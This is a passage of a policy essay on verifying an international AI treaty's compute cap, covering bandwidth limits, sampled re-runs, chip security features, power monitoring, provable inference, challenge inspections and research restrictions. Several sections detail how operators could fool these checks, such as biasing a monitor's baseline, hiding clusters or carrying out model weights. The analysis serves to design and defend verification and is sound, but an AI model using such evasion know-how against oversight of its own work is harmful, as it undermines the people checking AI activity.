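Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips (the data they can exchange per second) would hamper training much more than inference. When many chips train one model, each processes different data, and they must then combine their adjustments to the model, which contain one number for every parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full exchange is 140 gigabytes. Chips that use a trained model to answer questions only need to send text, at a few bytes per token.

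Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the code. If the outside link carried one megabyte a second, it could transmit about 250,000 tokens a second, but a 140-gigabyte exchange would take 39 hours, and a training run needs thousands of exchanges. With the hundredfold saving Google DeepMind's researchers achieved in distributed training, each exchange would take 23 minutes, so training would still be slow but might be feasible.

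The group's size is a bigger problem for a low cap. A group of 128 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days without sending anything over the slow link, though it would need about 250 years to reach 10²⁷. To enforce MIRI's cap this way, inspectors would need groups of about 16 chips or a second check inside each group. The largest models would be hard to run on smaller groups.

Reinforcement learning weakens the method further, because much of its computing is ordinary inference, used to generate attempts at a task. Many groups could generate attempts and send the text to one group that does the training. The generating groups would need updated parameters from time to time, so the slow link would still delay them. Scher and colleagues say only that training needs much more bandwidth "using the algorithms of 2025".

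### Re-running a sample of the work

Yonadav Shavit set out the basic scheme for checking an operator's declarations in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove that the run had produced those parameters, and inspectors could check by repeating parts of it. The MIRI draft lists declarations and re-running among its methods for checking both training and other kinds of work.

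Suppose the operator's log has one entry for each hour of work by each eight-chip server. At the end of each day, the operator gives inspectors a cryptographic hash of every entry, a short fingerprint that would no longer match the entry if anyone changed it. The inspectors then pick entries at random. For each one, the operator supplies the code, model and data to a computer that both sides trust, which repeats the work and compares the results.

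If a share *f* of the entries is false, a single random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. So the chance of catching it is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a single forbidden run that an operator spreads over a year and logs as permitted work.

| Site | Cap | Share of entries falsified | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
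|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.32% | About 940 |
| 100,000 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.032% | About 9,400 |
| 100,000 H100s | 10²⁷ FLOP | 32% | 8 |

One trusted eight-chip server could do even the 940 checks in 39 days, repeating less than 0.01% of the site's work. An operator who used all 10,000 chips to train the forbidden model would finish in 28 hours but would be easier to catch, because nearly every entry for those hours would be false. A few checks on the same day would reveal the run, whereas an annual audit might catch it only after the model existed.

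The formula assumes that the log covers every chip and that the operator can't predict which entries inspectors will choose. It also assumes that trusted computers can repeat an hour of one server's work in isolation, which is difficult if a model is spread over many servers. Finally, it assumes that a repeat always exposes a false entry. If repeats expose only half of the false entries, inspectors would need about 1,890 checks for the first row.

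An entry can also be true but incomplete. An operator might log an hour of answering questions when the server finished in 30 minutes and spent the rest of the hour on training. Repeating the work would produce the same answers, so inspectors also need to know how long it should have taken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, lists estimating this time as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. Rounding can also make a re-run differ from the original. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits, and after many steps a model may choose a different word. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which an operator could exploit by running a faster approximation of the declared model and using the time saved for something else.

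### Security features on the chip

A chip that kept its own reliable record would avoid much of this. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, and adapting these is the cheapest of three designs Ansari compares. It is also the weakest, because the counters are meant for debugging and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them.

The second design, by James Petrie, spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and can block essential functions unless it receives a valid licence. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The third design, FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), puts a separate processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that goes in or out of the chip. Scher and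 Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

Built-in metering will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the companies started now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

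Another difficulty is that China would have to trust a meter inside an NVIDIA chip, and the United States one inside a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues want a way to scan a finished chip and check that its circuits match the published design, but this too is an open problem. Ansari sets a more attainable standard for the hardware, that tampering should leave visible evidence even if nobody can prevent it. That suits a treaty with on-site inspectors, who could examine the enclosures and treat a broken one as a violation.

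The MIRI draft also allows for a mechanism that would let its Executive Council disable chips remotely if the council couldn't verify compliance. Anyone who stole control of such a mechanism could shut down another country's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

### Six layers

Each method has weaknesses, so Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. Inspectors would have to establish that declared work is what the operator says it is and complies with the rules. They would also have to account for all other computing at known sites and rule out hidden sites. The paper describes six largely independent layers of checks, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews.

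| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness or missing piece |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A record of each chip's activity | Vetted designs that chipmakers have adopted |
| Network taps | A copy of traffic between chips, to compare with declared work | A way to confirm a workload from its traffic |
| Power meters and other analogue sensors | A check that declared work adds up to the site's total | Reliable estimates of the power a workload should use |
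| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Hard to prove to third parties |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer, if fully built, could verify compliance alone. Using several layers helps even if each is much weaker than that. If each of the six layers caught a violation half the time and they failed independently, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. In practice, they wouldn't be fully independent. The network taps and the analogue sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a state that compromised the cluster could defeat both layers.

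The scheme is also meant to catch larger violations than the smallest ones MIRI wants to stop. Baker and colleagues address projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 40 times MIRI's cap.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more hopeful. It finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special-purpose hardware. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast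 majority of their methods needed years of research first. These conclusions are compatible, because Harack and colleagues also assume a few years of work. Scher and Thiergart add that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, so a government that wanted an agreement sooner could offer inspectors more access.

### Prototypes and tests in 2026

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published by TIME in August, describes a small group of engineers developing technology that could make a slowdown possible. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss methods including re-running, analogue sensors and cryptographic proofs, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the nonprofit FAR.AI, which co-hosted the meeting.

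Kimpson (2026) reports the most relevant published test in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson measured the current flowing to a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work, with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. The recordings covered 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar without needing examples of training or cheating.

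The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training hidden by five evasion strategies. One strategy was to alternate between training and declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of this, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This partly answers the doubts about disguised training, at least for one chip. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same false-alarm rate would mean about 27,000 alarms a day, though one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate from. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a run that breaks MIRI's cap within a year has to keep at least 32 chips busy, and those chips would set off alarms repeatedly.

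A more serious weakness is that the operator supplies the recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training as normal and raise no alarm later. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control what the chips run during the recording, which again means temporary access to code. Leaving permitted work out of the recording is easier to notice because it causes false alarms. When Kimpson omitted idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time.

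Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, works on the model's output instead of the electricity. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, without revealing the model's parameters. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the company says such proofs could help verify "AI pacing requirements". *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. After 39 minutes of preparation for each model, one H100 proved about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 to 21 seconds to check.

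Proving replies took about 72 times as much GPU capacity as generating them normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Proving one reply in every thousand, chosen by inspectors, would add about 7% to an operator's computing. Re-running the same sample would add only 0.1%, but inspectors would need a trusted computer with the model on it. Anthropic warns that the published protocol, its computer-checked version and the working code may not match exactly. A valid proof also doesn't show what else the chips did that day, so inspectors would still need to account for the remaining chip-hours.

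Cost estimates for a full system are rough. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about a proposal called Plan A, put the first round of verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion data centre, that percentage would be $10 million to $100 million. Governments that wanted a treaty could probably raise the money more easily than they could complete the engineering, which would take years.

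### Switching chips off

If the technical body decides that its methods don't provide enough assurance, the MIRI draft requires the operator to turn the chips off, and inspectors then check that they stay off. As the draft stands, either superpower could veto the order. A shutdown is much easier to verify than permitted use, because a disconnected hall draws almost no power and a seal on the circuit breaker shows whether anyone has reconnected it.

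David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, argues in the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down until verification tools allowed them to reopen. Scher and colleagues think continuous on-site monitoring could be enough until better technology matures. For a cap as low as theirs, David is probably closer to the truth, because inspectors with cameras and meters can't yet account for 99.7% of a large site's computing. Bandwidth limits around very small groups of chips might keep some services running, but otherwise the treaty would begin by cutting off most of the AI services people already use.

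That gives governments a good reason to pay for the engineering before they negotiate. It also weakens the threat to switch chips off, because a government whose hospitals and banks depended on those chips would be under pressure to accept poor evidence.

### What inspectors may see

To check compliance with a cap, inspectors need to know which chips were working, for how long, and whether the work changed a model's parameters. They rarely need the parameters themselves, and they need customers' messages only to repeat the inference that produced the replies.

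A trusted cluster is meant to protect these secrets while it repeats the sampled work. Both sides would examine its hardware and guard the building. The cluster would receive the operator's material and release only a verdict of match or mismatch. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", because each government would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. A network tap that copies traffic for inspectors would also be well suited to spying, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet taps and sensors extensively and limit what they can do.

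A check that reports only whether an operator's work matches the log would suit the MIRI draft, whose technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments. But it would keep the operator's code and data secret only if the work matched. After a mismatch, inspectors would want to see both to find out whether the cause was a violation or a software fault, and an operator with something to hide would cite confidentiality to refuse.

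Military data centres are harder to check. The MIRI draft allows lighter access to them, so inspectors would rely mostly on instruments, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. Re-running would be awkward too, since an army won't want to load its target-recognition software onto a computer it shares with a rival.

Bandwidth limits look like the best available option, because they don't require access to code. An army could divide its chips into sealed groups of 16 with slow links between them, and inspectors would only need to examine the cables and the seals. Laboratories that run physical simulations could accept chips restricted to high-precision arithmetic. Neither arrangement would suit an army that wants to run very large models, so the two governments would still have to negotiate over the sites where it would run them.

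### The problem of inference

All these methods are better at detecting training than at judging what a finished model is doing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. They accepted this weakness because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much.

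That judgement is more than a year old. MIRI estimates that a treaty would take a year or two to come into force, so the premise would still have to hold for the models of 2027 or 2028.

A model can speed up AI research noticeably without doing most of it. Suppose a model takes over a quarter of a company's AI research and does that part instantly. If the amount of work is fixed, the company finishes about 1.33 times as fast. If the model does half the research, the company finishes twice as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the model's work, or larger, if the model does work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

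In arguing that governments shouldn't wait and pause later, Scher and colleagues write that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, governance must control inference as well as training. The threshold for "substantially" is debatable, but a draft agreement meant to last for decades can't assume that no model will ever reach it. By their reasoning, negotiators would have to include rules on inference from the start or show that no existing model has reached that threshold. Scher and colleagues warn that such rules would be more invasive.

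Models that propose better algorithms still need computing to test them, and the draft's cap would limit those experiments. The draft also bans some research, whether a person or a model does the work. But experiments below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and each improvement they produced would weaken the cap.

One way to control inference is to check what people ask models to do. AI companies already screen requests for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon. AI research is harder to recognise, because a request to make matrix arithmetic run faster could come from a games studio or a secret AI laboratory. Inspectors would also have to read customers' messages, or trust software to read them.

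Another approach is to check who uses the computing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every slowdown plan short of shutting down the chips needs these audits, because a cheat can always use computing that nobody effectively monitors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts its research on more capable AI from 66% of its computing to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

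That might be accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%. It would be far too imprecise for MIRI's cap, since 6% of a year's work at a site with 10,000 H100s is enough for about 19 forbidden runs. The categories would also miss AI research by customers who rent a model, because the accounts would record it as outside use.

Inspectors could instead check which model is running. The parties would agree on a list of models too weak to do useful AI research, and declared sites could run only those. Inspectors could confirm the model's identity by re-running computations or using cryptographic proofs, without having to judge the purpose of each request. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in such checks, including in the plan *AI 2040*, which would verify inference first and training later. Lui warns against relying mostly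 on them. Verifying training is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue, whereas inference-only checks suit a complete pause.

A list would also mean withdrawing the models that people find most useful, including for programming. Scher and Thiergart suggest a milder alternative of building models that refuse to help violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more advanced ones. Inspectors would still need proof that a site was running the version that refuses.

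These controls apply only at declared sites. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep without monitoring are too few to train a forbidden model in a reasonable time, but plenty to run one. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 8-bit precision. Pogorelec's figures imply that one H100 normally handles nearly 8,000 tokens a second with Llama 4 Maverick, so 16 could run perhaps a thousand copies at 100 tokens a second each. Maverick is too weak to lead AI research, but a stronger model with a similar design would run about as fast.

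For models that companies keep private, Scher and Thiergart recommend security strong enough to stop the parameters from leaving a closely monitored data centre. No comparable measure can contain a model that people have already downloaded. If such a model could do useful AI research, the parties would have to lower the 16-chip limit, which is already difficult to enforce, or accept that some of this research would go undetected.

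## Challenge inspections of suspected sites

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a place where one party suspects another of cheating. The parties need these inspections because cameras, meters and re-runs work only at data centres that a state has declared, and a state could keep 10,000 chips in a building it left off the register. Satellite images, sales records or informants can raise the suspicion, but somebody usually has to go inside to confirm it.

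### The procedure in the MIRI draft

Suppose American analysts notice industrial cooling towers behind a warehouse in western China that isn't in the register. The United States could begin by asking China about it. Under the draft, China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain. Scher and colleagues borrowed this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and suspect that even five may be too long for AI.

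The United States could also request an inspection immediately if it had credible information about dangerous AI activities. The request would go to the Executive Council, which can ask anyone for more information, including countries outside the agreement. The council can then propose an inspection or drop the matter. It may also act without a request, based on analysis by the technical body's staff.

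An inspection needs the consensus of the council, so at first both the United States and China must agree. Once they do, China has 24 hours to open the warehouse. During those hours, other parties may monitor the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must accept the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of approved people for this purpose. The inspectors may tell the council only what is relevant to the agreement. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

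The article doesn't limit how long inspectors may stay, define how large a site can be, or list what they may open and measure. Negotiators would have to settle these terms in an annex.

The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has the same 24-hour period and quota of 20 visits, but a majority of its 15-member council can approve an inspection or raise the quota. The agency's own officials would carry out the inspections. Miotti's 2023 treaty leaves all rules on challenge inspections to the agency that its parties promise to negotiate.

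### Who can stop an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* puts the burden on those who want to prevent an inspection. Any party may demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, which they may do only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so an accused government would need 31 other members to block the inspection.

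The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would make it harder for an accusing state to get an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council would have to vote for it, and they would have 96 hours to decide. The treaty has never entered into force, so no state has used this procedure.

| Agreement | Votes needed | If the council is split | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
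| MIRI draft | Every council member | No inspection | Access 24 hours after approval |
| If Anyone Builds It | Majority of a council of 15 | No inspection | Access 24 hours after approval |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Three-quarters to stop it | Inspection goes ahead | Objections within 12 hours |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 | No inspection unless 30 vote for it | Decision within 96 hours |

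Of the four, only the MIRI draft lets an accused state block an inspection alone, provided the state sits on the council. Initially, this applies to the United States and China, which have the most chips and the most reason to suspect each other. Either could also block an inspection of another state, as China could if Japan asked to inspect a site in Russia.

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the chemical convention but did not adopt its voting rule. On a council of only the United States and China, that rule would bar both from voting whenever one accused the other. Nobody could block a request, so every request between them would succeed, and the quota of 20 would be the only protection against abuse. That may be better than the arrangement in the draft. Both governments would have to accept visits they didn't want, but they would know the maximum number in advance.

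The draft currently relies on each side's own intelligence to make up for the veto. The parties promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote intelligence, or to deliberately hide things from them. If China refused to open the warehouse, the United States would still have the images that made it suspicious and could count the refusal as further evidence.

But a refusal is ambiguous, because the warehouse might contain a missile laboratory that has nothing to do with AI, and China might rather be suspected than let Americans inside. A visit could settle the question in a way that satellites can't. Smaller countries are worse off, since few have satellites and spies good enough to check a superpower. They would depend on what Washington or Beijing chose to tell them.

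### A power that nobody has used

No government had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025, 28 years after it came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In those years the OPCW did send teams to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain over the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals, but under other, improvised arrangements.

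In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used a milder procedure against Russia, asking the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain a clarification. Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The five countries had concluded that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a lethal toxin, in a Russian prison in February 2024. In its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government blamed the Russian state and called on it to answer the five countries' questions in full.

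Governments are reluctant partly because an inspection that found nothing would damage the accuser's credibility and perhaps the inspectors' too, so a government needs to be nearly certain before it asks for one. Experts told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the convention's inspections suit large factories and stockpiles, whereas Russia could make nerve agents on a small scale and easily remove the traces. Hidden AI chips would pose the same problem, because a state could move 100 of them in a van, though it would struggle to get rid of the evidence of 10,000.

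Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari offer another explanation in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They use a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, and conclude that states don't invoke formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. That fits the case of Syria, which Russia protected. But the chemical convention can't provide much evidence for this explanation, because no state has requested a challenge inspection of a country without a patron either.

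They propose that anomalies in computing data from sources such as electricity grids, chip exports and traffic to cloud services trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would spare governments the embarrassment, but the trigger would have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 500 innocent buildings in a country each year, false alarms alone would trigger 25 visits, more than MIRI's quota. A small hidden cluster might also produce no anomaly at all.

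The IAEA used its equivalent power, the special inspection, against North Korea. In February 1993, after American satellite images pointed to hidden nuclear waste, the agency demanded access to two sites at Yongbyon. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the episode to show how much inspectors gain from the intelligence that governments share. The intelligence justified the demand, but the inspectors didn't get in. No voting rule would have helped, since the agency's board supported the request and it was North Korea that refused.

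The chemical inspectors also face administrative obstacles, because many members of the convention haven't made the standing arrangements it requires for urgent visits. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named an airport or other point of entry, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. About a tenth had given no usable answer about visas. An AI treaty that requires access within 24 hours would need these arrangements in place beforehand, because a visa delay alone could use up the whole period.

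### How many visits are enough

Governments argued about inspection quotas in early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Only underground tests required inspectors, because seismographs could not always tell them from earthquakes. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither figure came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate. The negotiators failed to agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

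Later treaties had larger quotas. The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, then 15, then 10. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18 a year. MIRI's figure of 20 is therefore in line with what the superpowers have accepted. However, those inspections were mostly at bases on agreed lists, and inspectors can learn more from 20 visits when they know where to look than when they are searching for an unlisted building.

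Suppose a country has 500 buildings that use enough power to hold a large cluster, and one of them does. If inspectors choose 20 at random each year, the chance that they visit the right one is:

20 ÷ 500 = 4%

Inspectors limited to 20 visits a year would need 25 years to visit each of 500 buildings once, and the chance of their visiting a particular building in a given year would be 4%. A government planning a secret project of two or three years could reasonably accept that risk. Shortening the list would help much more than adding a few visits. Raising the quota to 30 would increase the chance only to 6%, while using intelligence to cut the list to 40 buildings would increase it to 50%. With a list of 20, the inspectors could visit every building within a year.

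The quota is also the same for every country. Twenty visits would cover most of the plausible buildings in Luxembourg but very few in China or the United States. Scher and colleagues give no calculation for the number. A quota based on a country's electricity supply or number of chips would make more sense, but it would subject China and the United States to the most inspections, and both would have to approve it.

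### Informants

Much of the intelligence would have to come from people, especially about small sites and military ones. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA's rules don't protect someone who reports their own government, so their draft tries to protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, as well as their families and close associates. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for the report, and confidentiality agreements that would prevent a report are void. Other parties must offer asylum and safe travel documents. Mistreating an informant would itself be a violation.

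The asylum has precedents in American law. A 1949 law let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but worry that governments would see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

The technical body must protect informants' identities, but both superpowers see everything it receives. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret data centre to it would therefore also be reporting it to Beijing. Even without a name, the details of the report could identify the engineer if only a dozen people knew about the site. The draft also lets informants report to a foreign government, and a sensible informant would do that instead.

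The foreign government then has to persuade the council, on which the accused may have a seat, and the more evidence it presents, the more it endangers its source. A right to inspect without the accused's consent would reduce this problem, since the accuser would have fewer people to convince. It wouldn't remove the problem entirely, since even the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the accuser to supply the information behind its suspicion.

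### Too late to stop the run

Inspectors could rarely interrupt a forbidden training run at a large site. A site with 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's cap in about 28 hours, and one with 100,000 would reach it in under three hours. If both sites started training when the council approved the inspection, the smaller site's run would be 86% complete when the 24-hour deadline expired, and the larger site could have finished eight runs of that size by then.

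The timetable in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* is slower still. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It then has up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the edge of the site, and the two sides may negotiate the site's boundary for up to 72 more. The host must allow access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. With the minimum notice, the host could have five days before inspectors enter, enough for four forbidden runs on 10,000 H100s.

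Smaller clusters and higher caps give inspectors more time. A hundred H100s need 117 days to reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 100,000 need the same time to reach a cap of 10²⁷, so inspectors could arrive while the run is still under way. At a large site under a low cap, they should look for the chips rather than the run. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of about 130 kilograms each, or about 160 tonnes in total. Nobody could remove all of that in a day without satellites or observers at the gate detecting it.

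Someone could carry out the finished model much more easily, on a thumb-sized drive. The chemical convention doesn't allow inspectors to search people or private cars leaving a site. The MIRI draft does allow these searches, which are necessary, but someone could still send the model out over a data cable. Negotiators could require the host to disconnect the site from outside networks as soon as the council approves a visit, though inspectors at the gate would find this hard to check.

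The draft also gives an accused superpower too much warning. China would learn of an American request while the council was still discussing it, before the 24 hours began and before anyone had the right to search vehicles. Under the chemical convention, the accuser can withhold the exact location until 12 hours before the team is due to land. MIRI could copy this rule, but it probably wouldn't work while the accused has to approve the visit, because no government would agree to an inspection without knowing where it was.

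### Managed access

Governments accept challenge inspections partly because they can hide things that aren't relevant to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out how this practice, known as managed access, works. A host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let only one inspector into a particularly sensitive room. It can also offer to open only some of the buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which.

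A host that limits inspectors' access has to find another way to answer their questions. It might lift part of the cover on a machine it won't let them examine, or let them look into a room from the doorway. It may not cite national security to hide a breach.

An AI inspection can work under these rules, even though its purpose is to examine computers. The MIRI draft forbids any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared site, whatever it is doing, so the inspectors don't have to read code or find out what the chips were computing. They need to open the cabinets, identify the chips and count them, and they can do all of this with the screens off and the storage drives sealed.

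Letting inspectors choose a sample of rooms can also work, if the chips take up enough space. If the host of a military building with 40 rooms lets inspectors choose any 10, they have only a 25% chance of finding chips kept in a single room, but about a 96% chance if the chips fill 10 rooms. A large cluster would probably be spread over many rooms, while a cluster of 50 chips would fit in a cupboard in one room, which the inspectors would probably miss.

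Managed access is much less useful when inspectors are suspicious of the work being done rather than the chips. They might make an unscheduled visit to a declared data centre they suspect of running a disguised training job, or to a laboratory they suspect of doing banned research. If the host logged off the computers, it would remove the evidence. For these cases, the treaty would need to provide for a trusted computer to re-run the work, or require certain records to stay available.

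### False accusations and spying

A government could request inspections to harass a rival or to see inside its military sites. The chemical convention has safeguards against this besides the council's vote on requests. After each inspection, the council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one, and it may make an abusive accuser pay some of the cost. The convention also bars citizens of the accusing and accused countries from the inspection team. The MIRI draft includes neither the penalty nor the bar on citizens. It relies on its council's consensus to stop abusive requests, so an accused superpower could also block a justified one.

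Inspections unavoidably expose some sensitive information, even when everyone behaves well. Daley argues that the access that reassures one side may also reveal something its armed forces could exploit, and that better AI makes this worse. Software that helps analysts spot violations in photographs and traffic logs will also help them infer things the host didn't mean to reveal. For example, a photograph of a cable tray might show how an air-defence centre connects its computers.

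MIRI's rules on secrecy also conflict with each other here. Inspectors should pass on only what is relevant, but whatever they write down will reach the rival government. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its inspectors from documenting unrelated matters and from keeping anything that turns out to be irrelevant. An AI treaty would need at least those restrictions, along with cameras that stay in the host's custody until both sides agree on which pictures to release.

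Who employs the inspectors also matters. In the Uppsala database, two-party treaties relied on the parties to inspect each other 95% of the time, while treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty should have institutional inspectors, partly because their findings are harder to dismiss as political. Americans would believe an American team that found nothing in China, but if the team found chips, China could say it had lied. This is a good reason to prefer the agency's staff for challenge inspections, even if the treaty otherwise lets the United States and China inspect each other.

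Regular use might do more than penalties to make inspections acceptable. Each side routinely used its quota under the INF Treaty, so a visit didn't amount to an accusation and a clean result embarrassed nobody. Negotiators could let each party to an AI treaty use some of its 20 visits without giving a reason. Governments could then request an inspection without being nearly certain of a violation, and a visit prompted by an informant's tip could pass as routine. However, both superpowers would have to open buildings of the other's choosing every year, including some that hold secrets unrelated to AI, whereas the INF quotas applied only to listed sites.

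## Checking limits on AI research

A state could declare every chip, open every building to inspectors and still weaken the cap by finding better algorithms. If these cut the computing needed to a third each year, a job that takes 10,000 H100s when the treaty begins would take about 120 four years later, too few for satellites to find. More efficient chips cause a similar problem. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre using them needs less electricity for the same performance, which makes it easier to hide.

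The MIRI draft and the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website restrict research as well as training. Hausenloy and colleagues, Aguirre, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead lower the cap as algorithms improve. *A Narrow Path* comes closer to restricting research, by proposing licences for modifying models. Lowering the cap doesn't restrict research, but it works only while inspectors can still find the clusters big enough to exceed it.

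### What the drafts forbid

The MIRI draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes software research on training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable, make them much cheaper to train, or allow training outside monitored sites. It also includes hardware research on better ways to manufacture AI chips and on designs for faster or more efficient ones.

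A Research Controls division in the technical body would classify each restricted topic as banned or controlled. States must prevent banned research, and nobody may fund, teach, publish or host it. Controlled research may continue if the state monitors it and lets the division review it. The draft assigns no topics to either class. The division would presumably ban work on an algorithm that cut training costs tenfold, and might only control a safety study that involved retraining a general-purpose model. All other research is unrestricted, and the draft encourages work on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

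Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It* is broader. It restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable or more efficient.

Applying MIRI's narrower wording requires predicting where research will lead, which is hard. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper on machine translation, which is a specific application. Their best model took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of MIRI's monitoring threshold. An official applying the draft's definitions that year could easily have classed the project as unrestricted. The draft's examples also leave out ways of improving a finished model's performance, such as better prompts, although its commentary says the ban must cover algorithms used in inference.

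### The approved list

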